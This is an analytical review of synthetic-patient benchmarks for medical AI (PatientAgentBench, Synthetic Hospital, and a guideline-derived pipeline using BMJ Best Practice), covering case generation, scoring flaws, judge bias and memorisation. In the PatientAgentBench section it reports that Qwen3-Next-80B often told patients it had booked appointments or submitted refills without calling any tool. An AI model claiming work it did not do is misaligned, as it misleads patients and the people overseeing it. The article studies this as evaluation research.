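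Each case starts as a seed, a short list of attributes: the patient's condition, its severity, the task, age group, sex, gender, preferred form of care and personality. The software draws each attribute independently according to set weights. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an LLM from Anthropic, then turns the seed into a full profile in a single call. The profile includes an address, insurance, a pharmacy and two to five medicines with doses and remaining refills. The LLM also writes a short story about the patient's symptoms and reasons for seeking help. Vatanparvar and colleagues describe no further stages or validators.

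One seed combined type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease with a question about medicines. It produced Marisol Vega-Reyes, a 27-year-old transgender man who has taken ibuprofen every day for three weeks for back pain. His ankles are now swollen and he is passing less urine. His record also lists lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. He doesn't know that ibuprofen can damage kidneys that are already diseased, especially when taken with lisinopril. The assistant receives his list of medicines but not his story, so it has to ask about his symptoms and connect them with the list.

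Before the conversation starts, the software builds a small health service around the patient, with four to six offices, 10 to 15 clinicians and appointments over the next two weeks. The assistant has 15 tools for using this service, and its actions change the record. Once it books an appointment, nobody can book that slot again. Requesting a refill reduces the number of remaining refills by one, but the request fails if the medicine is no longer active, no refills remain or the patient has no pharmacy on file.

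The scorers can therefore compare what the assistant told the patient with a log of what it did. Qwen3-Next-80B, the weakest of the ten models tested, frequently told patients that it had booked an appointment or submitted a refill when it had not used any tool. A scorer who saw only the conversation would probably have credited it with completing the task.

Vatanparvar and colleagues ran every model on the same 1,200 scenarios. They applied the same 102 criteria to every conversation instead of writing criteria for each case, and two LLM judges scored six qualities from 1 to 5. The hardest was triage, working out how urgently a patient needs care. The share of conversations with at least adequate triage ranged from 32% for the weakest models to 88% for Claude Opus 4.8.

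Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest overall score and GPT-5.5 the second highest. These two models were also the judges, and a Claude model had written the patients. The researchers acknowledge that judges may favour text in their own style, and they chose judges from two companies to limit this. On each quality, the judges' scores were within one point of the clinicians' average in 79% to 93% of conversations. One point is a wide margin on a five-point scale, so this measure allows for large, consistent differences. On clinical safety, the judges scored 0.95 points lower than the clinicians on average.

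The patient's personality affected the scores more than any other attribute. Just over half of the patients are cooperative, and the others are anxious, terse, stoic, skeptical or confused. Triage was worst with skeptical, stoic and terse patients, who offer little information and resist advice. GPT-5.5's triage score differed by 0.79 points between the personalities it handled best and worst. A benchmark with only cooperative patients would not have revealed this weakness, though simulated skeptics may not behave like real ones.

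Two-thirds of the scenarios involve several illnesses or medicines, and 49% of the patients are transgender or non-binary. The researchers chose this mix to make the test difficult and to have enough patients in each group to compare scores. They did not try to match the population of a real clinic.

Licensed clinicians rated the realism of the cases in a sample of 75 conversations. The profiles averaged 4.91 out of 5 and the conversations 4.78. Of the profile ratings, 97% were the top grade, meaning that the patient was indistinguishable from one in a real health record. However, the study included no real records for comparison. The remaining 3% must have averaged about 2 to bring the mean down to 4.91, so the few faults clinicians saw were serious. One patient had end-stage kidney disease with no cause in the record. In the conversations, some patients used clinical jargon such as "crisis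 level symptoms".

These ratings are surprisingly high for profiles written in one call, since one-pass records scored so poorly in Patient-Zero's tests. But the judges and scales were different. The profiles are also much shorter than Patient-Zero's records and contain no examination findings or laboratory results, so the LLM has fewer chances to contradict itself.

High ratings for individual cases can also hide a narrow range of patients. In *Synthetic Patient–Physician Conversations Simulated by Large Language Models*, Haider, Prabha and colleagues (2025) had four LLMs write 40 plastic surgery consultations. Three clinically trained raters scored them above 4.5 out of 5 on average for realism and medical accuracy. But all 40 patients were women between 25 and 65, and ten were named Maria, even though the procedures included hand surgery and nose reshaping. PatientAgentBench avoids this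 problem by sampling the patient's age and sex before the LLM writes anything.

### Why PatientAgentBench keeps impossible patients

As in the early simulators, drawing the attributes independently produces some impossible patients, such as a pregnant man or a child with a disease that occurs almost only in old age. Patient-Zero's rules reject such profiles, and MedDialogRubrics has a validator to detect them. In PatientAgentBench, the LLM labels them "infeasible" when it writes the profile, and Vatanparvar and colleagues deliberately keep them. These profiles make up 2% of the set, or about 24 cases.

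The researchers keep these cases to test whether an assistant notices that the data can't be right and raises the problem, for example by asking the patient. Real records contain false entries, so an assistant that reads that a man is pregnant should suspect a mistake in the record before it recommends a scan. Because the cases are labelled, testers can score them separately and know what the assistant should have noticed. Impossible patients without a label would only add errors to the results. Some probably remain in the set, since the LLM that assigned the labels also wrote the profiles and may have missed contradictions.

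The weaker models did badly on the infeasible cases. GPT-OSS-120B's average score for clinical safety fell from 3.35 on ordinary cases to 2.67, and Qwen3-Next-80B's fell from 2.95 to 2.30. With about 24 cases, chance could easily shift these averages by 0.3 or 0.4 points, but both drops are larger than that, so they are probably real. Vatanparvar and colleagues found that these models tended to proceed as though the contradictory data were consistent. But the safety score also covers emergencies, drug interactions and much else, so it doesn't measure how often a model noticed the contradiction.

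When a real hospital record lists the wrong sex, the patient can correct it. In an infeasible PatientAgentBench case, the patient agent can't, because it has the same profile as the assistant. An assistant that asks the right question may therefore get the same contradiction back. A tester could avoid this by putting the error only in the assistant's copy of the record and giving the patient agent the correct version.

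## Synthetic Hospital: fixing the correct answers before writing the charts

In MedDialogRubrics, software generated the patient first, and LLMs and experts then decided what a good doctor would ask. In September 2026, Park and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University released Synthetic Hospital, which reverses this order. They fixed the correct answers to medical student exam questions as the ground truth before having an LLM turn the questions into charts.

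The benchmark has 1,268 patients with 5,602 encounters (clinic visits or hospital stays), and anyone may download and share it. One of them is patient 1973, the 58-year-old man with three encounters over sixteen months.

### From exam questions to a graph

In the first stage, ordinary code reads 7,003 exam questions and about 54,000 flashcards into a common format. The questions follow the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). Each one describes a patient in a paragraph, offers several answers and explains which is correct. Patient 1973 comes from three of them:

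| Question | Patient described | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | A man of 52 with type 2 diabetes and high blood pressure, who has abdominal pain that has moved and is in shock | Perforated appendicitis with septic shock |
| B | A man of 58 with type 2 diabetes, who is thirsty, confused and passing a lot of urine | Hyperosmolar hyperglycaemic state, a dangerous rise in blood sugar |
| C | A man of 58 with diabetes and kidney disease, who has a fever and too much carbon dioxide in his blood | Acute hypercapnic respiratory failure |

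In the second stage, an LLM called Kimi 2.5 reads each question with its answer and explanation. It lists the diagnoses and clinical findings, and marks each finding as key, supporting, background or a distractor. For question B it listed 26 findings, marking the excess urine as key and the patient's diabetes drug, metformin, as background.

Software then matches these terms to standard medical vocabularies: ICD-10-CM for diagnoses, SNOMED CT for clinical terms in general, and LOINC for laboratory tests. Kimi generates a candidate ICD-10-CM code for each diagnosis, and the software accepts it if the official table lists it as a complete, billable code. The software accepted the candidate code for 83.2% of diagnoses, matched another 4.5% by name, kept an unconfirmed code for 7.3%, and left 5.0% without a code.

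This procedure rejects codes that don't exist, but it can accept a real code for the wrong disease. Patient 1973's perforated appendicitis has the code K35.890, which Find-A-Code's *ICD-10-CM Diagnosis Codes in Group K35* describes as appendicitis "without perforation or gangrene". CMS (2022), the US agency that runs Medicare, lists K35.32 and K35.33 among the codes for a perforated appendix. The mistake doesn't affect the score for his case, because the scorer compares only the first three characters.

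The software stores the results as a graph, with questions, diagnoses and findings as points and the relationships between them as links. Kimi also classifies how each finding relates to a diagnosis, on a scale that includes "pathognomonic" (found only in that disease), "commonly seen" and "rules out". The graph has 52,082 of these links between findings and diagnoses.

### Three questions become one patient

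The third stage groups questions that could describe the same person. Two questions are compatible if their patients have the same sex and age band, are close in age, and don't contradict each other on smoking or drinking. The permitted age gap is two years for children, seven for people aged 36 to 60, and ten for those over 60. A question can join a group only if it is compatible with every member and shares a diagnosis with at least one of them. Wrong answers to the exam questions don't count as shared diagnoses.

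Questions A, B and C all involve type 2 diabetes and acute kidney injury, so they can form a group. A group can have up to three questions if every correct answer is an acute illness, and up to five or eight if some are chronic. As a result, 705 patients have two or three encounters, while 331 have eight. The software left out 1,401 questions, mostly because it found no suitable questions to group them with.

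Software forms the groups without an LLM. Kimi then writes a profile for each patient and puts the encounters in order with dates. Patient 1973's profile includes chronic kidney disease, six medicines and a history of smoking. Kimi scheduled the appendicitis first, the blood sugar crisis eight months later and the respiratory failure at month sixteen. Code then assembles each note from the text of the exam question and fills missing sections, such as allergies, from the profile. In later encounters, Kimi rewrites the account of the present illness to mention what happened before. Its instructions allow only one or two new opening sentences and no new findings.

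By Park and colleagues' own counts, 28,433 of the 59,964 sections in the released charts (47%) have no source section in an exam question, because Kimi supplied the main complaint or the code filled the section from Kimi's profile. This limits their claim that every statement in a chart can be traced to its source material.

The profile can also introduce mistakes. Patient 1973's lists an earlier appendectomy, but the first of his three illnesses is appendicitis. The operation would make sense as history by his second encounter, but before the first it would have left only a stump, not an appendix that could perforate. His age may also be inconsistent. Question A describes a man of 52, but the software sets a patient's age to the group's median, which is 58 here. The software copies the account of the first illness unchanged, and the paper describes no step that would correct an age stated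 there. A physician reviewed generated records for plausibility, but the paper doesn't report how many or what the review found.

### Why the answers do not depend on the writer

In the fourth stage, code computes the ground truth from the graph. For the diagnosis task, the ground truth is the set of correct answers to the patient's exam questions, as chosen by the people who wrote the exam. These answers stay the same whichever LLM writes the chart, so a mistake in the text can't become part of the answer key, as it can when someone labels a chart after an LLM writes it. A mistake can still make the test unfair, because if the LLM leaves a finding out of the chart, the scoring will still require the tested system to report it.

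The other three tasks depend more on language models:

| Task | What the tested system does | Where an LLM affects the ground truth |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Lists the patient's diagnoses | Kimi turns the exam answer into a named diagnosis, suggests its code and labels it acute or chronic |
| Summary | Summarises the chart | Kimi decides which findings are key |
| Retrieval | Finds the chart sections that bear on the diagnoses | Kimi decides which findings are key and how they relate to the diagnoses |
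| Imaging | Works out what a doctor wanted to learn from a scan | An LLM writes the reference answer |

The ground truth for summaries is fixed before the chart exists, but it isn't independent of language models, because it depends partly on what Kimi judged important in an exam question. A second version of the summary task requires a summary suited to one specialty, such as cardiology.

The imaging task is the only one in which the LLM writes the reference answer, and patient 1973's appendectomy seems to have influenced that answer. The LLM received his profile along with the correct diagnosis, and its list of possible causes of his abdominal pain begins with stump appendicitis.

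For the diagnosis task, each correct answer has a weight from 1 to 3 for severity. The score combines two fractions:

R = (weights of the correct diagnoses found) ÷ (weights of all correct diagnoses)

P = (correct diagnoses found) ÷ (diagnoses listed)

score = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)

Patient 1973's diagnoses have weights of 2 for appendicitis, 2 for the blood sugar crisis and 3 for respiratory failure. Suppose a model finds appendicitis and respiratory failure, misses the blood sugar crisis, and adds pancreatitis, which the chart never mentions. Then R is 5/7, P is 2/3, and the score is 0.69. If the model also lists the patient's high blood pressure, the score stays the same, because the scorer ignores diagnoses that are in the chart but not in the answer key. Park and colleagues call this rule "chart-neutral".

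The weights and the code matching both produce odd results for this patient. Septic shock can kill within hours, and sepsis is on the list of critical conditions that get a weight of 3, but the software weights his case by the appendicitis code and so treats it as moderate. The matching compares only the first three characters of each code, so the blood sugar crisis (E11.01) matches ordinary type 2 diabetes (E11.9). A model that lists "type 2 diabetes", which the chart states outright, therefore gets full credit for recognising the crisis.

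The fifth stage puts the finished charts into a simulated hospital record system. The record system uses FHIR, a format Synthea can also export, and gives an AI 13 tools for searching a chart in steps, much as a clinician would.

### A blinded test with ten physicians

To test whether the synthetic charts look real, Park and colleagues asked ten licensed physicians to label the same ten charts, five synthetic and five from MIMIC-IV, as real or synthetic. The physicians were right in 53 of the 100 judgments (95% confidence interval 43% to 63%). They correctly labelled 52% of the real charts and 54% of the synthetic ones.

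The researchers reformatted the real charts before showing them to the physicians, because anyone familiar with MIMIC notes could have recognised them immediately by their layout and the gaps where names and dates used to be. Their code sorted each real note into the same sections as the synthetic ones, filled the gaps with consistent fictional names, and shifted the dates into 2020 to 2024. It also spelled out abbreviated laboratory tests, with units and normal ranges, and reduced each radiology report to its conclusion.

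They then removed sections that only one kind of chart could have. They cut the social history from the synthetic charts, because MIMIC removes it from real notes, and cut the demographics and the assessment and plan from the real charts. If a chart was too long, the code dropped its last admissions. It didn't change the wording of sentences, so a real note could still read "No CP or SOB" (no chest pain or shortness of breath) where a synthetic one would use a full sentence.

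This was a sensible way to test whether a chart's clinical content reveals that it is synthetic. It can't show that the synthetic charts resemble those in a hospital's record system, because the conversion removed much of what makes real charts hard to read.

A result near 50% also does not prove that the two kinds of chart are equivalent. The interval is compatible with guessing, but also with a modest ability to tell them apart. If physicians could actually classify 60% of such charts correctly, a test with 100 judgments would fail to detect this slightly more than half the time. To show equivalence, the researchers would have to choose a margin beforehand, such as 45% to 55%, and collect enough judgments for the whole interval to fit inside it, which would take at least several hundred.

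It would also take more charts. Having ten physicians read each chart gives a better estimate for those ten charts, but five real charts are too few to represent the variety in a hospital, and five synthetic ones are too few to represent all 1,268. Some cues may exist, since judgments that physicians made with complete confidence were 70% accurate, compared with 52% for those made with 80% confidence. But the paper doesn't give the number of judgments in each group, and the physicians agreed with each other no more than chance would predict, so they didn't share a reliable cue. The best physician got nine of ten right. If all ten had been guessing, the chance of at least one doing that well would be about 10%.

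The result is similar to that of Patient-Zero's smaller physician test, though better documented.

### How the graph compares with a physician's list

The researchers also checked the links between diagnoses, which determine what belongs in a summary for a specialist. For example, a summary for a cardiologist should mention a kidney finding if the patient's kidney disease is linked to his heart failure. Before they built the graph, a physician listed 119 pairs of conditions that should be linked, such as diabetes and chronic kidney disease.

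The finished graph contains 111 of the 119 pairs (93%). The software found 96 of the 119 (81%) from SNOMED CT, shared body sites and shared findings. A physician added the other 15 in the graph by hand, including the link between atrial fibrillation and strokes caused by clots from the heart. These additions improve the benchmark, but they shouldn't count as evidence that the automatic method works, because they came from the list used to test it.

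The eight missing pairs mostly involve conditions with few signs in common. For example, severe vomiting in pregnancy can lead to Wernicke encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by a lack of vitamin B1. The signs of Wernicke encephalopathy are confusion and paralysed eye muscles, so the software had no shared finding to link the two conditions. Park and colleagues could have recovered such pairs by lowering the threshold for a link, but they expected this to add many false ones.

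They haven't counted the false links already in the graph. Without that count the 93% is hard to interpret, because a graph that linked every diagnosis to every other would score 100%. The check also covers only links between diagnoses. No physician tested Kimi's labels for key findings or its links between findings and diagnoses, which the summary and retrieval scores depend on.

### Rewriting the charts with another model

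Kimi wrote the charts and was also one of the ten models tested, so it might have had an advantage in reading its own style. To find out, the researchers had GPT 5.3 rewrite the profiles and narratives of 100 patients while the diagnoses, findings, laboratory values and order of events stayed the same. They then tested four models on both versions. The table gives the change in score when GPT 5.3 wrote the charts:

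| Model tested | Diagnosis | Summary | Retrieval | Imaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi 2.5 | +0.025 | −0.004 | −0.074 | −0.032 |
| GPT 5.3 | −0.010 | −0.003 | −0.144 | −0.012 |
| Opus 4.6 | +0.003 | +0.003 | −0.087 | −0.020 |
| GLM 5 | −0.021 | +0.027 | −0.058 | −0.041 |

Diagnosis and summary scores hardly changed. Kimi didn't score lower when another model wrote the charts, and GPT 5.3 didn't score higher on charts it had written itself.

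Retrieval is the exception. Every model scored lower on the new charts, GPT 5.3 most of all. The order of the four models also changed substantially, with a correlation of −0.40 between the two rankings (1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse). One possible cause is that the scorer credits each finding only in a particular section, so if GPT 5.3 moved a symptom to another section, a model that found it there would get no credit. Park and colleagues instead conclude that the change of writer made retrieval harder for all the models without favouring any of them. GPT 5.3 did not gain from reading its own charts, which supports their conclusion, but the result also shows that retrieval scores depend on how a chart is worded, even when the ground truth is unchanged.

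The evidence on the other tasks is a little weaker than the paper suggests. The paper describes the ranking on those tasks as preserved because the correlations were 0.80, but with four models, this means two adjacent models swapped places on each task. Each comparison uses 48 to 135 items, so small advantages would be hard to detect. The paper also announces a formal test of whether the changes stay within 0.05 but doesn't report the results.

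GPT 5.3 rewrote the text but not the graph. If Kimi tends to pick the same findings as important when it summarises a chart as it did when it labelled them, it would have an advantage in both versions. Testing this would require extracting the findings again with a different LLM. Opus 4.6 scored higher than Kimi on the summaries, so the scores show no obvious sign of such an advantage.

### How models and physicians scored

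The main test used 200 of the 1,268 patients. Seven physicians did three of the tasks and the diagnosis task on 13 patients, so the rows below don't cover the same cases. The retrieval column shows the share of a system's top five sections that were relevant.

| Tested | Diagnosis | Summary | Retrieval | Imaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi 2.5 | 0.732 | 0.532 | 0.811 | 0.517 |
| GPT 5.3 | 0.703 | 0.489 | 0.833 | 0.518 |
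| Gemini 3.1 | 0.681 | 0.502 | 0.809 | 0.496 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.615 | 0.550 | 0.816 | 0.473 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.536 | 0.403 | 0.741 | 0.406 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.287 | 0.385 | 0.804 | 0.418 |
| Physicians, average | 0.664 | 0.051 | 0.888 | 0.282 |
| Physicians, range | 0.21–0.89 | 0.01–0.10 | 0.79–0.96 | 0.21–0.35 |

These models date from 2025 and early 2026, and several of their developers have since released stronger ones, so the scores don't measure what AI can do now. Park and colleagues report that, on matched patients, the best model diagnosed about as well as the average physician but much less well than the best physician.

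The physicians' low summary scores reflect the scoring method more than their ability. The scorer looks for up to 20 key findings, and doctors write short summaries that leave most of them out. Their score of 0.051 probably means that they wrote summaries as they would at work. The models' prompt for this task also included coded versions of findings in the chart, which raised GPT 5.3's score from 0.320 to 0.411 in a pilot.

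The limit of 20 findings can also exclude later encounters. For patient 1973, the software reached the limit before the third encounter, so a summary could omit his respiratory failure and still receive full marks, even though the models are asked for his current problems. The average list has 18.8 findings, so most patients must be at or near the limit, and for someone with eight encounters the score probably depends on the first few.

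A program that picked five chart sections at random would score about 0.71 on retrieval, because 71% of all sections count as relevant. Llama 4 Scout's 0.741 is barely better than that, and the best model's 0.833 is less impressive than it seems. This weakens the paper's conclusion that finding evidence in a chart is a more mature skill than diagnosis, even though retrieval looks like the models' best task. The physicians did better than any model on average.

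The diagnosis task has a shortcut because the software adds a list of the patient's earlier diagnoses to the note at each later encounter. By patient 1973's third encounter, his chart already lists a perforated appendix and a blood sugar crisis, so the model only has to work out the respiratory failure. The researchers hide the assessment and plan sections, which may state the answer, but they don't describe hiding this list.

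A program that copied the last list without any medical reasoning would score 0.73 on patient 1973, because R would be 4/7 and P would be 1. Across all 1,268 patients it would average roughly 0.8, if each encounter adds one new diagnosis and all diagnoses have equal weight. That is higher than any of the ten models scored when given the chart in a single prompt. The models seem to lose most of their points by listing too many diagnoses, since even for Kimi only 69% of the counted diagnoses were correct.

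The shortcut may also explain a surprising result from the simulated record system. Three models used the 13 tools to search the charts of 100 patients, taking up to 40 actions each, and all three diagnosed better than when they received the chart all at once. Llama 4 Scout, the weakest of them, improved from 0.554 to 0.894 and overtook GPT 5.3, which reached 0.841. The researchers attribute the gains to assembling evidence from several encounters. They may be right, but an agent that opened the most recent note and copied its list would do almost as well, and the paper doesn't report which sections the agents read.

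On the other tasks, working in steps mostly lowered the scores. GPT 5.3's summary score fell from 0.342 to 0.142, and its retrieval score fell from 0.826 to 0.674, which is below random picking. Scores fell partly because sessions that ended without a readable answer scored zero.

### What exam questions leave out

Exam writers choose cases because they teach something, so the benchmark's mix of diseases is nothing like a clinic's. Park and colleagues compared the share of diagnoses in each chapter of ICD-10 with the exam questions and with 11,481 Synthea patients:

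| Type of diagnosis | Synthetic Hospital | Exam questions | Synthea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hormones and metabolism | 13.8% | 10.1% | 3.1% |
| Heart and circulation | 12.6% | 9.6% | 1.4% |
| Infections | 5.5% | 7.5% | 0.1% |
| Cancers and other growths | 5.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |
| Health status and contact with services | 9.3% | 2.9% | 56.8% |

As intended, the benchmark resembles its source much more than it resembles Synthea. But Synthea is a simulation, and the researchers didn't compare the benchmark with real patients. They tested ten pairs of diseases that are known to occur together, and all ten did so in the synthetic patients. For instance, the odds of chronic kidney disease were 14 times as high in patients with type 2 diabetes as in those without it. The grouping rule makes such a result likely because it builds patients from questions that share a diagnosis, and the test doesn't show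 that 14 is the correct ratio.

Licensing exam questions are also limited by their text, which relies on standardised phrasing and textbook knowledge, as Medical Economics (2026) notes in its report on BRIDGE, a benchmark built from real clinical text. Question writers make sure that the patient's description contains enough information to reach the answer, but a hospital chart may not.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that they don't simulate missing entries, contradictions or documentation errors, and that rare or atypical cases may be under-represented. They could use code to add such faults without losing the ground truth, because the graph would still contain anything deleted from a chart. The contradictions currently in the charts, such as patient 1973's appendectomy, are accidental and unlabelled.

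### Whether the models had seen the questions before

The exam questions are public, so LLM developers may have trained their models on them. A model that has memorized question B and its answer could diagnose patient 1973's second illness without reasoning, since his chart repeats much of the question's text. Synthetic Hospital includes 268 patients whose answers only the researchers' scorer can access. This stops people from looking up those answers in the benchmark, but the original exam questions and answers are still online.

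Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested how familiar current models are with medical exam questions. They gave 12 models only the answer choices from 2,576 questions and asked them to reconstruct each question. The two best models reconstructed about 26% of the questions, and the weakest reconstructed 9%. This is imperfect evidence that the models had memorized the questions, because a model can sometimes guess a question from distinctive choices.

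The models were also more accurate on questions they could reconstruct. The difference averaged 7.4 percentage points when they saw the answer choices and 14.5 points when they didn't. The second figure is more relevant to Synthetic Hospital, which offers no choices. If a quarter of its questions were familiar, and familiarity caused the whole 14.5-point difference, the average result would be inflated by about 3.6 points. The true effect may well be smaller, because easy questions are probably also easier to reconstruct. For every model, the largest group was questions it answered correctly but couldn't reconstruct, so memory doesn't explain most of the models' success.

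In the same study, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% when the answer choices were removed. This may partly explain why Synthetic Hospital is harder than the exams it came from, since its diagnosis task requires naming the disease unprompted as well as reading a long chart.

Park and colleagues report no test for prior exposure. They could ask each model to reconstruct the source questions and then compare its scores on familiar and unfamiliar cases. A difference would suggest prior exposure, but similar scores wouldn't rule it out, because a model can learn from a text without being able to repeat it.

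Real records have the same problem. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) found that models trained further on medical text reproduced 10% to 20% of selected passages, measured in runs of 30 tokens (words or parts of words). For a benchmark based on MIMIC, *EarlyDx* (2026) gave models the first half of real radiology reports and asked them to continue. An open model showed no sign of having seen the reports, but the test could not rule out that the commercial models had, even though access to MIMIC is restricted.

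## BMJ Best Practice: turning clinical guidance into test cases

Clinical guidance covers many patients because it sets out how treatment should change with the severity of the disease, the patient's other illnesses and the drugs that have already failed. An exam question describes only one patient and has one right answer. Editors also revise guidance as evidence changes, while the answer to an old exam question stays the same.

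*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026), released by a team at Google in November 2026, describes a method for turning clinical guidance into invented patients. The team started with 436 monographs from BMJ Best Practice, a reference work that doctors consult while they treat patients. Each monograph covers one topic, and 354 of them are US editions and 82 are international ones. Google's language model Gemini 3 Flash extracts from each monograph the diseases that resemble the condition, the tests for it, its complications, and its treatment as a branching tree.

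### One tree, two patients

*MedGuideX* (2026) formally defines such a tree. A recommendation is a function Y = f(X), where X is the list of facts about a patient and Y is what the guideline recommends. Each branching point in the tree is a yes-or-no question, such as whether the patient is 65 or older, and each endpoint is a recommendation. A patient's answers determine a path from the top of the tree to one endpoint. To create a test case, a developer chooses a path and then has an LLM write a patient whose answers follow it.

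Bergamaschi and colleagues illustrate this with a shortened tree for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that starts in the upper chambers of the heart. One branch is for unstable patients, who need cardioversion, an electric shock timed to the heartbeat. Another is for stable outpatients, who need a drug to slow the heart, an anticoagulant to prevent clots, and help with their risk factors. The two patients below are made up to fit those branches:

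| | Unstable branch | Stable branch |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Man of 67 in the emergency department, pulse 168, blood pressure 76/44, confused | Man of 67 in a clinic, pulse 112, blood pressure 134/82, palpitations for three weeks |
| Correct treatment | Immediate shock | Rate-slowing drug, anticoagulant, help with risk factors |
| If he got the other man's treatment | He could die while the tablets took effect | The shock could dislodge a clot and cause a stroke |

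Both men have the same diagnosis, so a model that recognises atrial fibrillation and always gives the standard advice will fail one of them.

The tree also has to record how treatments combine. The stable man needs the anticoagulant and the rate-slowing drug, which can be either a beta blocker or a calcium-channel blocker. The extraction prompt specifies separate entries for treatments that go together, options within one entry for alternatives, and a further branch for treatments to try after a failure. If the software read "or" as "and", the answer key would require both rate-slowing drugs when one is enough.

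Gemini writes two to four candidate patients, including atypical and borderline ones, for each path, test, complication or similar disease. Patient-Zero's validators probably remove many unusual patients, so it helps to request them explicitly. But every case must contain enough detail to determine each decision on the path, which rules out patients whom two doctors could reasonably place on different branches. The paper doesn't report how many of the atypical drafts were kept.

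### Checking the guidance, then the patient

The first checks run before any synthetic patient is generated. Ordinary code confirms that the tree has no loops, no required field is empty and every endpoint has a treatment. Gemini then compares the extracted material with the monograph in two separate reviews, looking for omissions, unsafe advice and anything the monograph doesn't contain. Even a correct drug dose counts as an error if it isn't in the monograph. Gemini repairs the faulty entries, and the software checks them again.

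The second round checks the patient case. Code looks for missing fields and removes traces of the source, such as the reference codes of British guidelines. Gemini then compares the case with the extracted path and afterwards with the monograph, looking for details that would lead to a different branch and for text that reveals the answer. This round allows more invented detail than the first, since a patient needs an age, a job and a temperature that no guideline could supply, but the treatment must still come from the source. If a case fails, Gemini rewrites it up to five times.

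Cases that pass can go through a final edit for realism, which replaces "high fever" with a reading such as 39.2°C and makes sure every current medicine has a matching diagnosis. Real charts often list a drug without the reason for it, so this edit probably makes the cases tidier than a hospital's records.

The pipeline produced 32,653 validated cases, of which 32,621 had no warnings. These figures exclude drafts that failed validation, and Bergamaschi and colleagues don't report how many failed or what share of the finished cases a doctor would find faulty. They acknowledge that specialists did not review the cases individually. They also found occasional confusion about the care setting and rare errors in the trees.

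A similar project does give an error rate. In *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 to turn 2,274 English and Chinese guidelines into trees and wrote 42,353 cases, one for each path. They found problems in fewer than 0.5% of the paths and fewer than 1% of the cases from a sample of 500 guidelines. An LLM did part of the checking, so the true rates may be higher.

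Questions that give away their own answers can pass automated quality checks. For *MedGUIDE*, an earlier benchmark, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) generated 16,000 multiple-choice questions from 55 cancer treatment trees and discarded more than half after automated quality scoring. The example they print describes a man with leukaemia, states that "the plan is to initiate arsenic trioxide", and then asks for the appropriate next step. The correct option is arsenic trioxide. Google's check for leaked answers targets this fault.

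There is also indirect evidence that most of Google's cases are sound. When Gemini 3.8 Flash was given the extracted section that a case was based on, it produced an acceptable plan 96.2% of the time, so a reader with the source can usually reach the reference answer. Some failures came from the test itself. One case about investigations for Crohn's disease required an antibiotic that appears only in the monograph's treatment section, which the model had not been given.

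### When the guidance changes

The core benchmark has 3,200 cases, 800 for each of the four kinds of extracted material. Two further sets, with 630 and 731 cases, test whether a model follows the latest guidance and the right country's guidance.

For the first set, Gemini 3.8 Flash compared US monographs from December 2025 with the same monographs in September 2026. Editors had revised 283 topics, and 140 of the revisions changed what a doctor should do. One resulting case is a 57-year-old man with mildly raised blood pressure and an 8.4% ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. The risk threshold for recommending drugs had dropped from 10% to 7.5%, so he should now get a prescription. Under the old guidance, he would have been advised to change his habits first.

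The regional set works the same way. A 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes has a 4.5% risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years. The US edition recommends a statin for anyone aged 40 to 75 with diabetes, while the international edition, following British guidance, doesn't routinely recommend one when the risk is below 10%. The ground truth for her case therefore depends on where she lives.

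On the updated cases, seven Gemini models followed the new guidance 70.9% of the time on average. Web search added 4.6 percentage points, and giving them the revised monograph added 15.0. With the outdated monograph, every model scored lower than it did unaided. On the regional cases, the models scored 11.1 points higher with US patients than with international ones. The correct monograph reduced this gap to 5.4 points.

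Developers can run the pipeline again whenever the guidance changes, which is an advantage over exam questions. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) describes a similar system that automatically regenerates its questions from each new edition of cancer guidelines. But each rerun also introduces new extraction errors that someone has to look for.

### The grader and the physicians

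An LLM judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, grades each plan. It gives 4 for a plan that follows the guidance or offers an appropriate alternative, 3 for a minor deviation, 2 for a significant but not immediately dangerous one, and 1 for a dangerous one. "Adherence" is the share of plans that get a 4.

The judge gave the same grade as physicians to 178 of 200 AI-written plans (89.0%) and came within one grade on 192 (96.0%). These figures make the judge look more reliable than it is. The physicians saw an earlier version of the judge's grade and confirmed or corrected it, which would have biased them towards agreement. The researchers then tuned the judge's instructions on the same 200 cases. And since the physicians gave 158 of the plans a 4, a judge that always answered 4 would have agreed with them 79% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.67.

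The judge also passed 13 of the 42 plans that physicians marked down, rating them as adherent. It caught the only dangerous plan in the sample, but one case is almost no evidence about how it handles dangerous advice.

Without help, the seven models scored between 71.6% and 83.1% on the core cases. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 96.2% with only the relevant section of the monograph, but 92.4% with the full monograph. The extra text can mislead a model. In one case, the patient has back pain and a weak foot, which calls for an immediate MRI scan. With the full monograph, the model usually delayed the scan because it applied the rule for simple back pain lasting less than six weeks.

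The judge grades the final plan but not the reasoning behind it. Chen and colleagues scored both and found that Qwen3-235B reached the correct decision more often than GPT-5.4 (75.8% of cases versus 63.1%) but followed the guideline's steps less closely.

Nine primary care physicians also worked through 200 cases, with one physician per case. Each wrote a plan with the usual references but no AI, then read a plan from Gemini 3 Flash and could revise their own. The same LLM judge graded both versions:

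| Type of case | Cases | Physician alone | Physician with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care | 95 | 61% | 74% |
| Emergency or general hospital care | 52 | 52% | 73% |
| Specialist care | 53 | 30% | 60% |
| All | 200 | 50.5% | 70.0% |

The AI's advice raised the grades of 51 plans and lowered those of six. More than half of the cases fell outside the physicians' normal work, which partly explains the low starting score. No comparison group revised its plans without AI, so some of the gain may come from taking a second look.

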